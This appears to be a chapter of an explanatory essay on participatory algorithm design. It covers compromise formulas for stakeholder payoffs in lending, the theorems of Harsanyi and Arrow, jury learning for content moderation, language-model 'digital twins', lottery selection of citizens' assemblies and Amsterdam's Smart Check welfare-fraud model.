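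Vineis and colleagues tested five compromise rules, including maximin and Nash bargaining but not the weighted sum. Proportional fairness picks the action with the largest sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, so it always picks the same action as the plain product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measures each party's gain as a share of the most that party could have gained, and makes the smallest share as large as possible. Compromise programming picks the action closest to an ideal point where every party gets its best payoff. In the loan example, compromise programming with equal weights picks the smaller loan, and so does Kalai–Smorodinsky if both parties get 0 when they disagree.

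### The tests on loans and home visits

The first test used public records from Lending Club, an American lending company. The actions were the three in the example, and the outcomes were full, partial and no repayment. The parties were a bank that wanted profit, an applicant who wanted the loan but cared about the burden of repaying it, and a regulator who wanted financial stability and credit for vulnerable people.

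Vineis and colleagues compared the compromise rules with simpler strategies that served one party or relied on the predicted outcome alone. The simpler strategies tended to be more accurate, but they did worse on equal approval rates and recommended a narrower range of actions. The compromise rules did better on the measures taken together. More training data and a stronger prediction model raised the accuracy and profit of the simpler strategies, but didn't clearly change how the compromise rules compared with them.

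The other test used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve young children's cognitive scores. The program had to decide which families to visit, based on 25 facts about each child and family. A healthcare provider wanted better scores but also considered the cost of visits, a policy maker gave extra weight to equality between groups, and a parent cared only about the child's score. A strategy that maximised scores recommended visits for everyone. The compromise rules let the researchers compare who would receive visits under different balances between the three parties' preferences.

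Vineis and colleagues wrote the payoffs for both tests from simple assumptions about what each party would want, rather than collecting them from real banks, borrowers, regulators or parents. They then added random noise to imitate the variation between people. They acknowledge that payoffs made this way can misrepresent people, especially disadvantaged people whom nobody has consulted.

The tests therefore show that the method runs and how the rules behave under those assumptions, but they are weak evidence that the parties would accept its compromises. Some results also follow from the set-up. The regulator's payoffs rewarded lending to vulnerable applicants, so it isn't surprising that rules that included those payoffs did better on equality than a strategy that served only the bank.

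The trade-off between performance and fairness became sharper in the strictest version of the loan test, where the payoffs were more selfish. The bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment, and the applicant wanted approval whatever the chance of repaying. A lender using the framework would need to find out how selfish its real applicants and managers are.

### Comparing payoffs between people

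Suppose the applicant in the example uses a scale that doubles every payoff, so that the full loan is worth 2.0, the smaller loan 1.4 and refusal 0. The applicant's preferences haven't changed, but the 80/20 weighted sum is now 0.72 for the full loan, 0.76 for the smaller loan and 0.72 for refusal, so the choice moves from refusal to the smaller loan. Doubling the scale has the same effect as raising the applicant's share of the weight from 20% to a third.

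The Nash product doesn't have this problem. Doubling the applicant's payoffs doubles every product, so the smaller loan still wins, by 0.84 to 0.80. The product does depend on where the scale starts, which is why the payoff from disagreement matters so much. Maximin also picks the smaller loan after the doubling, but halving the applicant's original payoffs would switch it to the full loan. The smaller loan's lowest payoff would then be the applicant's 0.35, which is less than the full loan's lowest payoff, the lender's 0.4.

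Vineis and colleagues put everyone's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 to make them comparable. They say this involves no loss of generality, which is wrong for a weighted sum or maximin. If each party's worst result counts as 0 and its best as 1, the formula treats one loan as equally important to a lender with thousands of customers and to a family buying its only home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want people with more at stake to have more power, would object that the rescaling removes the difference in stakes.

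Economists have argued for nearly a century about whether anyone can compare payoffs between people. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) starts with a person who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering that requires comparing differences, meaning how much each friend would gain. Adding up payoffs also requires comparing differences, while maximin requires comparing levels to identify who is worst off.

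In the loan example, maximin rules out the full loan because it would leave the lender at 0.4 and the applicant at 1.0. Vineis and colleagues describe maximin as a safeguard for the most disadvantaged party, but here it protects the bank. Anyone who finds this absurd is comparing the two parties' levels and has concluded that their scales don't match.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins influentially criticised comparisons between people's payoffs, arguing that people can look into their own minds but have only indirect evidence about anyone else's. Harsanyi replied that differences between people's payoffs must have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If we knew these causes and a person's circumstances, we could work out the payoff from general psychological laws. He accepted that we know little about those laws and so often make mistakes, but argued that a judgement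 can be meaningful even if it could be mistaken. He thought the difficulty was serious only in unusual cases, such as judging how much others enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparing utility between people, drawing on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement a person can notice counts as one unit for everybody, payoffs have a common scale. This unit would be hard to measure for a loan, but it shows what a common unit might be.

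Both defences concern people, and a bank isn't a person. A bad loan costs each shareholder a little and may raise the interest that other borrowers pay. Anyone weighing the bank's payoff against the applicant's should trace the bank's loss to these people. Vineis and colleagues allow a party to be a "symbolic entity", which makes the method easy to apply but also makes it easy to give an organisation a payoff without asking whose welfare it represents.

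### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's earlier aggregation theorem gives a reason to prefer the weighted sum over other formulas. It appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics.

The theorem concerns prospects, which are actions with uncertain results. It assumes that each person's evaluation of prospects and the overall moral evaluation both follow expected utility theory, which scores a prospect by multiplying each result's payoff by its probability and adding the products. It also assumes a Pareto principle: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. These premises imply that the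 overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its payoffs to the individuals.

The loan example shows why. On this approach, the applicant's payoff of 0.7 for the smaller loan means that the applicant would be equally happy with a 70% chance of the best result and a 30% chance of the worst. Let *S* be the overall value of a pair of payoffs, with the lender's first, and set *S*(0, 0) = 0 and *S*(1, 1) = 1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives the parties (0.6, 0.7) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (0.6, 0) and tails gives (0, 0.7). The lender has an even chance of 0.6 or 0 in both, and the applicant has an even chance of 0.7 or 0. Both tosses are equally good for each party, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall:

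$$\tfrac{1}{2}S(0.6,\,0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}S(0,\,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}S(0.6,\,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}S(0,\,0.7)$$

Since *S*(0, 0) is 0, the value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts. The lender would be equally happy with 0.6 for certain or a 60% chance of 1, and the applicant gets 0 either way, so *S*(0.6, 0) is 0.6 times *S*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the applicant. Writing *w* for *S*(1, 0) and *v* for *S*(0, 1) gives

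$$S(0.6,\,0.7) = 0.6w + 0.7v$$

The theorem requires only that *w* and *v* be above zero. Equal weights satisfy it, and so does the 80/20 split that leads to the loan being refused. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so anyone can build the weights into the scales and then take a plain sum. The theorem therefore can't settle the dispute between the lender and the applicant until someone has compared their payoffs. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who doesn't know whose place they will occupy.

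Critics reject the theorem's premises or question what it proves. One objection, originally from the economist Peter Diamond, concerns fair chances. Suppose two equally deserving applicants want the last available loan. An equally weighted sum of their payoffs gives the same score to choosing the first applicant, choosing the second or tossing a coin, although many people think the coin is fairer. The Nash product, applied to expected payoffs, ranks the coin higher, with a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 against 0 for choosing either applicant outright. Anyone who accepts this ranking must deny that moral evaluation follows expected utility theory. Other critics accept expected utility theory but reject the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects.

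The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but saw little ethical content in it. The payoffs come from choices between gambles, so a cautious applicant might value the smaller loan at 0.7 mainly because they dislike risk. The sum of such numbers may not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with a separate measure of people's utility that involves no gambles. They show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank results by a weighted sum of these utilities. This brings the theorem closer to utilitarianism but does not determine the weights.

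### Arrow's theorem and what rankings leave out

People often find it easier to rank options than to put numbers on them, but a ranking contains less information. In the loan example, the lender ranks refusal first, the smaller loan second and the full loan last, and the applicant ranks them in reverse. Under the Borda rule, all three get 2 points. The rankings don't show that the smaller loan gives both parties much of what they want.

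Rankings also create a more general difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the middle of the twentieth century. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Suppose the rule must also satisfy two conditions. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must too, and the group's order of any two options must depend only on how individuals order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions, meaning that one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

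Every rule for combining rankings lacks at least one desirable property. The Borda rule violates independence, because an option that can't win can still change the winner. Majority votes on each pair of options satisfy independence but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) blames the independence condition for the problem. Pearce argues that Arrow imposed it under the influence of logical positivism, whose adherents distrusted claims nobody could verify by observation, and that economists were wrong to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox. There is a good case for this view, because independence forbids a rule from using relevant evidence. For example, if an applicant ranks ten other offers between the smaller loan and refusal, that is some evidence of how much worse refusal would be.

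Payoffs avoid Arrow's result if people can compare them. The weighted sum for each loan depends only on that loan's payoffs, so adding another offer doesn't change the order of the others. Rescaling each party's payoffs to run from its worst available option to its best removes this advantage. With all three options, the lender's payoffs become 0, 0.4 and 1, and the smaller loan has the highest equally weighted sum, at 1.1 to 1.0. If a new law ruled out refusal, the lender's payoffs for the two loans would become 0 and 1, the applicant's would become 1 and 0, and the loans would tie.

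### Exaggerated payoffs

A party that knows the formula can often gain by misstating its payoffs. Under the equal sum, honest answers lead to the full loan, the outcome the lender likes least. If the lender claims that the full loan is worth 0 instead of 0.4, the smaller loan wins by 1.3 to 1.0.

Under the Nash product, a party gains nothing by inflating all its payoffs by the same factor, but it can still gain by exaggerating selectively. If the applicant says the smaller loan is worth 0.6 instead of 0.7, that loan's product falls to 0.36 and the full loan wins with 0.40. Under maximin, the applicant would have to report a value below 0.4 to get the same result. When each party gives 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to everything else, all three options score 0 under both formulas, so neither formula can rank them.

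Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) assume in the workshop version of their work, *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, that payoffs reflect what each party really wants, and they leave strategic behaviour to future research. They have also argued that their framework isn't meant to imitate a negotiation, in which people adjust their demands to one another's. But that doesn't give a lender any reason to be honest when it supplies the payoffs.

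*Beyond Predictions*, by Vineis and colleagues, gives a mathematical bound for cases where a group of parties can distort their payoffs by no more than a fixed amount. It limits how far the formula's overall score on the user's criteria can fall, and it depends on how sensitive the formula is to small changes. Someone running the system can use the bound to judge how bad the damage could be. But the parties still have an incentive to distort their payoffs, and an applicant could lose a loan because the lender exaggerated, even if the overall score falls only slightly.

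No formula can remove the incentive to misstate preferences in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Vineis and colleagues cite alongside Arrow's, shows that if at least three options can win, every rule for choosing one from people's rankings either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards people for giving a false ranking. Allan Gibbard's version also covers rules based on stated payoffs, as long as they don't use chance. Designers can do better in special cases, for instance by taking the median when everyone is choosing a single cut-off, or by using rules made for judges who are also candidates.

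Another reply, which Vineis and colleagues allow, is to replace stated payoffs with measured effects. A lender's accounts show what it earns or loses on each type of loan, so an outsider could check its claim that a full loan is worth nothing to it. Measuring how much a refusal harms an applicant is harder, and would mean following rejected applicants to see whether they found other credit or lost a home.

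The lender also has more opportunity to exaggerate than applicants do. If a program learns the applicant's payoffs from thousands of people, one false answer will hardly change the model, and most applicants won't know the formula. The lender supplies all the answers for its side and may have chosen the formula itself. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the lender's payoffs.

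## Choosing representatives: simulated juries and citizens' panels

A designer who gives everyone an equal vote still influences the result by choosing who votes. If women hold six of the twelve seats on a jury, they have half the influence, as they would under a formula that gave their group a weight of 50%. A group's share of the seats determines its influence even when nobody plans that share, so equal votes in Pittsburgh would have favoured the recipient organisations.

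### A jury of predicted opinions

Online platforms train models to detect abusive comments by paying annotators to rate examples and having the model learn to imitate the ratings. When annotators disagree, developers usually go with the majority, so the model learns the views of whichever group supplied the most annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposed that developers should choose explicitly whose ratings count. The decision makers here are the platform's developers and moderators. The decision subjects are the people who post comments, though the people those comments attack also have a lot at stake.

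The method starts with a model that predicts how each annotator would rate any comment. This model combines a language model, which processes the text, with a recommender system like those film services use to predict what viewers will like. The developer then decides which groups fill the seats on a jury, usually of twelve. A program draws annotators at random from those groups, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median average as the verdict, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

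The researchers used an existing dataset in which five annotators had rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also stated their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

Changing one seat on a jury can reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment concerns a minority whose members would rate its toxicity 2, while everyone else would rate it 0.6. If the minority has three of the 12 seats, the average is (3 × 2 + 9 × 0.6)/12 = 0.95, and the comment stays up. With four seats, the average is 1.07, and the comment counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict.

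The result also depends on how the jury combines its ratings. If each juror voted "toxic" or "not toxic", the minority would lose 8 to 4 and need seven seats to win. Averaging the ratings lets four people who find the comment clearly toxic outweigh eight who find it nearly harmless.

### How accurate the juries were, and what they changed

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that the model had not seen in training. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The standard classifier's average error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for White annotators (0.87). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with average errors of 0.65 and 0.60.

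Errors partly cancel out when the model averages its predictions for several people. For juries of ten real annotators, jury learning missed the average rating by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.27 could still reverse a close verdict, such as the 0.95 in the example.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to choose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The original annotators were 74% White. The share of non-White people on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that among the annotators, or about three-quarters of the seats, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's. Annotators had disagreed more than usual about the comments whose classification changed.

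The make-up of the juries can't explain all of that 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the prediction model. The two models give different predictions even for the same ten people, so some decisions would probably have changed with the original mix of annotators. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the original mix and once with the moderators' mix.

Jury learning also lets the developer choose the jurors, and a developer could exclude a group on purpose. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let people object to it, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the removal of a juror on improper grounds. They also warn that a company could blame its jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility.

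### Language models that answer as real people

Jury learning needed at least 20 ratings from every juror. Researchers have since tried to simulate people with large language models, which can answer questions on any subject. A *digital twin* is a language model given information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. If twins were accurate, a university could consult a thousand simulated applicants in an afternoon.

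Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, describe two encouraging early studies. In one, researchers built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. But Peng and colleagues note that the survey may have overlapped with the interviews or the model's training data.

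In a harder test, researchers gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions so that it could act as that person's "twin". They then put new questions to both the people and their twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answers are to the person's, and a score of 1 means that they always match. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

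| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins built from the 500 answers were hardly more accurate than twins built from 14 facts such as age, race and party. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, but it remained weak. Peng and colleagues also calculate that the twins' average answer was only about as reliable as the average from ten real people.

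The twins also tended to be stereotyped and too alike. This is a serious fault on a jury, because if a model answers mainly from a juror's race, gender and politics, it matters little which people fill a group's seats. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) reports a related problem. In its studies of four language models, with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, the models misportrayed groups and understated the differences within them.

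Jury learning seems to have gained more than the twins did from data about the individual. On Peng and colleagues' scale, it scored about 0.85 and the standard classifier about 0.78, a gain of seven percentage points, compared with just over one for the twins. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed. A likely reason is that jury learning predicted people's ratings of comments from their ratings of other comments, while the twins answered questions on new subjects.

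Language models have improved a great deal since those tests, but researchers were still studying the problem in late 2026. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) is about why richer personas, the descriptions a model answers from, fail to reproduce individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) is about simulated respondents whose answers depend too heavily on their descriptions. For now, simulated applicants or patients are better suited to testing a questionnaire than to voting.

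### Why a lottery needs quotas

Citizens' assemblies bring together real people, chosen by lottery, to hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, some assemblies only advise, while others have the power to decide. A hospital network or a university could use an assembly to choose the weights in a score.

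Organisers of a citizens' panel invite thousands of people at random, but *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5% agree to take part. Some groups, such as graduates, are more likely to accept than others. To correct this, organisers set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of seats for people with certain features.

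Suppose a town invites 10,000 residents to apply for 40 seats, and 40% of those invited are graduates.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Volunteers | 200 (5%) | 120 (2%) |
| Expected seats if every volunteer has the same chance | 25 | 15 |
| Seats under quotas that match the town | 16 | 24 |
| A volunteer's chance under the quotas | 8% | 20% |
| An invited person's chance under the quotas | 0.4% | 0.4% |

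The quotas account for how likely each group is to volunteer, so every invited person has the same chance of getting a seat. They look unfair to the graduates who volunteered, because their chance is less than half that of the other volunteers. But a lottery with equal chances for all volunteers would have given graduates 25 of the 40 seats, which would have given more weight to the opinions of groups more willing to attend.

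### Keeping the chances as equal as possible

Real panels have quotas for four to eight features at once, such as age, gender, region and education, so it can be hard to find any panel that meets them all. The older algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues examined added people one at a time, in a way meant to avoid breaking a quota later. It did not take into account each volunteer's overall chance of being selected.

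Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The quotas require two young people and one old person, with at least one man and one woman. Only five panels qualify:

- Alice, Bob and Ciara
- Alice, Bob and Dan
- Bob, Ciara and Dan
- Alice, Dan and Ella
- Ciara, Dan and Ella

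With three seats for five people, the quotas prevent everyone from having an equal 60% chance. Bob and Ella compete for one seat, so their chances must add up to 100%, and the lower of the two is highest when each has 50%. The three young people share the other two seats, so they can have 67% each.

Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, finds a lottery with exactly these chances. It applies the maximin rule to chances of selection, making the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it gives the five panels, in the order listed, probabilities of 1/3, 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/4. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every valid panel were equally likely.

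| Volunteer | Older algorithm | LEXIMIN | Equally likely panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Bob | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Ciara | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Dan | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| Ella | 33% | 50% | 40% |

A real assembly has too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, repeating this until no such panel exists. The lottery is then as fair as the quotas allow, and LEXIMIN draws one panel from it.

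The researchers compared the two algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The largest assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance under the older algorithm and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The older algorithm gave the lowest chances to people with several features that were common among the volunteers. By June 2021, one organisation had already used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

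Under LEXIMIN, a graduate in the invented town could raise their chance of selection from 8% to about 20% by claiming not to have a degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable to false claims because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. Keeping the highest chance as low as possible does limit high chances, but it doesn't raise low ones and often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all.

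LEXIMIN also tends to use only a small number of panels, so two volunteers may almost always be selected together or almost never. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose making every valid panel equally likely, as in the last column of the table. Their program could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The resulting panels tended to include more varied combinations of features. When the researchers removed the quotas for one category, such as age, the panels were also more likely to meet those quotas by chance. Individuals' chances of selection are less equal under this method, as with Dan and Ella, but a second version of the program lets organisers set each person's chance in advance.

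Quotas can ensure that a panel has enough young men without degrees, but they will be young men who were willing to give up their weekends to discuss policy, and no algorithm can fix this more basic problem. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the work of Flanigan and colleagues, expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members and covering childcare, so that more of the people they invite can accept.

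A lottery could still have improved the kidney survey, which reached few people who were waiting for a transplant. OPTN keeps the national waiting list, so it could have invited patients at random from the list and reserved places for them.

### A survey open to anyone

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked visitors to a music website to help design a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. An agency could use such a model to decide whom to target with information. The researchers used no lottery or quotas to choose participants, who had come to the site to play a game in which they guessed whether AI had made a piece of music. In all, 517 people from around the world answered at least one of eight questions about the design, and the researchers gave every participant equal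 weight.

One question asked which racial and ethnic groups' data the model should learn from. Out of 511 possible combinations, about half the participants chose to keep every group. The second most common answer was to use only White people's data. Simson and colleagues suspect that the wording of the introduction may have encouraged this. Participants were somewhat more likely to include their own group, so a different mix of participants could have produced different totals.

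The researchers also asked participants whether to measure fairness between groups by comparing sensitivity, the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies, or precision, the share of people labelled as insured who are. The participants split almost evenly. A majority vote would have depended on who happened to visit the website that month, and the researchers kept both measures.

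They also built all 16,352 models that the design choices allowed. The most popular one came close to the best available balance between predictive performance and fairness, on either measure. This suggests that people without training can make reasonable choices about a model. It is weaker evidence that they understood the trade-offs, because most of the winning answers amounted to leaving the data unchanged.

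Simson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants don't represent the public. They also didn't set out to recruit the decision subjects, Americans with incomes below $30,000. A survey with ten times as many visitors would have had the same fault. A panel of 40 people from the affected group could have spent a weekend learning what sensitivity and precision mean. Simson and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce existing power inequalities. They suggest letting participants rule out unacceptable options and developers choose among the rest.

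### Who should hold the seats

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually give each group seats in proportion to its share of the population. This treats people as equals and leaves the organisers little room to favour a group, which makes it a good default when a decision affects everyone about equally. But proportional seats do little for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a jury of twelve drawn at random has a 54% chance of including none of its members, and a panel of 40 still has a 13% chance. A quota can guarantee the group a seat or two, but its members can still win only by persuading the others.

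Most of the moderators who designed juries for Gordon and colleagues did not allocate seats in proportion to each group's share of the population. Ten of the 16 gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. The researchers also describe juries whose make-up depends on the comment. For example, six seats might be fixed, while the other six go to women when the subject is sexual harassment. The argument for giving targeted groups more seats is that people who face the most harm have the most at stake.

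But more than one group can be exposed to harm. Gordon and colleagues mention an activist whose posts a platform removes, who also has a stake in how the platform defines abuse. Six of the moderators expected their juries to label more comments as toxic. Giving extra seats only to people attacked in comments would therefore favour one side of the dispute. A jury chosen by exposure to harm should also have seats for people who are likely to have legitimate posts removed.

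Seven moderators cited a group's knowledge or experience of the issues. This claim to expertise is strong when the question is what a comment means. For example, a transgender person may recognise an insult that other readers miss. But whether the platform should remove the insult is a question about values. That person has a stake in the answer but no special authority on it. A platform could use a different jury for each question.

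All these schemes assume that a member can represent a group, but the accuracy tests suggest that one person represents it poorly. The standard classifier had an average error of 0.90. Gordon and colleagues' model reduced this to 0.81 when given only an annotator's groups, and to 0.61 when also given the annotator's identity, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Filling several seats with different members of a group shows its range of opinion better than filling one seat with a supposedly typical member.

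Members of a citizens' panel also have no mandate from the people they resemble. Nobody elected the young men on the panel, and other young men can't replace them if they dislike the result. The pantry staff in Pittsburgh who spoke for their clients had no mandate either, and they didn't share their clients' circumstances, whereas panel members at least speak from their own experience.

Members may also change their minds as they hear evidence, as some participants in Pittsburgh did when they wrote their own rules. A simulated juror can't do this, because the model predicts from answers the person has already given. Political theorists who favour assemblies see this change as the purpose of meeting, since the panel is supposed to reach the conclusions the whole population would reach if it heard the same arguments. But the rest of the population hasn't heard them, so a panel that reports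 its conclusions without the arguments may struggle to convince the people it was chosen to resemble.

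## Consulted without a vote: welfare checks in Amsterdam and school places in San Francisco

Public bodies often ask people for their views on an algorithm but keep the decision for themselves. Amsterdam asked a council of benefit recipients and advocates about a model for checking welfare applications. The council advised the city to stop, but the city still tested the model on real applicants. In San Francisco, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm followed their rankings as far as it could. But the school district had already decided the algorithm's goals and which children would have priority.

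### A model to decide whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home without warning. Payments may be late while this goes on. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

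In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check of welfare applications. The city's own data scientists and fraud investigators worked on it. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. They expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, which can follow when the city demands benefits back. The decision makers were the welfare department and the alderman for social affairs, and the decision subjects were the applicants.

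Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects a score. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In the process described by Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the model, one employee would check whether a flagged case needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

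### Advice the city had to weigh but could reject

Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in how they run the welfare system. Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats for recipients and most of the rest for organisations that represented them. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that created the Council, required the city executive to weigh the Council's advice expressly, but the executive did not have to follow it. The Council had four weeks to give advice and could take four more. After that, the city could decide without the advice.

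Some members depended on the department they were advising, so the ordinance required the city to make sure that recipients did not suffer for having served on the Council.

City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the reporters that everyone was against the project. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to end it. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to the amount of personal data involved and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

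The Council also called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The arithmetic supports its concern. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation, says caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. At that rate they would flag 70 of 1,000 applicants, and even if they caught all 30 frauds, they would send 40 other people for investigation. But this objection also applies to the existing checks, which the city was promising Smart Check would reduce.

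After the advice, the city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and it used fewer facts overall. It also took more care to show that it handled personal data responsibly. These changes dealt with how the model worked, but the Council mainly objected to having a model at all. The Council took no further part in the project.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved Smart Check. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported it, because members were emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right, but if officials expected a refusal and planned to continue anyway, they were consulting the Council only about details.

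### Bias that changed direction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The percentages below are the shares of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

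| Who or what chose the cases | Groups with more wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested on past applications | Men (by 14%); non-Dutch nationals (by 30%); non-Western nationals (almost twice as many as Western nationals) |
| Corrected model, tested on past applications | Men; hardly any gap by nationality |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Women (by 22%); Dutch nationals; applicants with children |

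The city had to choose a measure of fairness before it could correct the model. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model on three measures related to wrong flags.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for an applicant with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

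The model disadvantaged Dutch nationals on the second measure. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

Applicants with nothing to investigate might prefer the third measure, as good borrowers would in the loan example. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were in this position. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard. But it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The Council could have advised on the choice of measure. City staff presented a bias analysis to it, but the published accounts of the consultation don't mention members being asked which measure to use.

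To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western nationals, it gave less weight to cases that had needed investigating and more to cases that had not. For Western nationals, it did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

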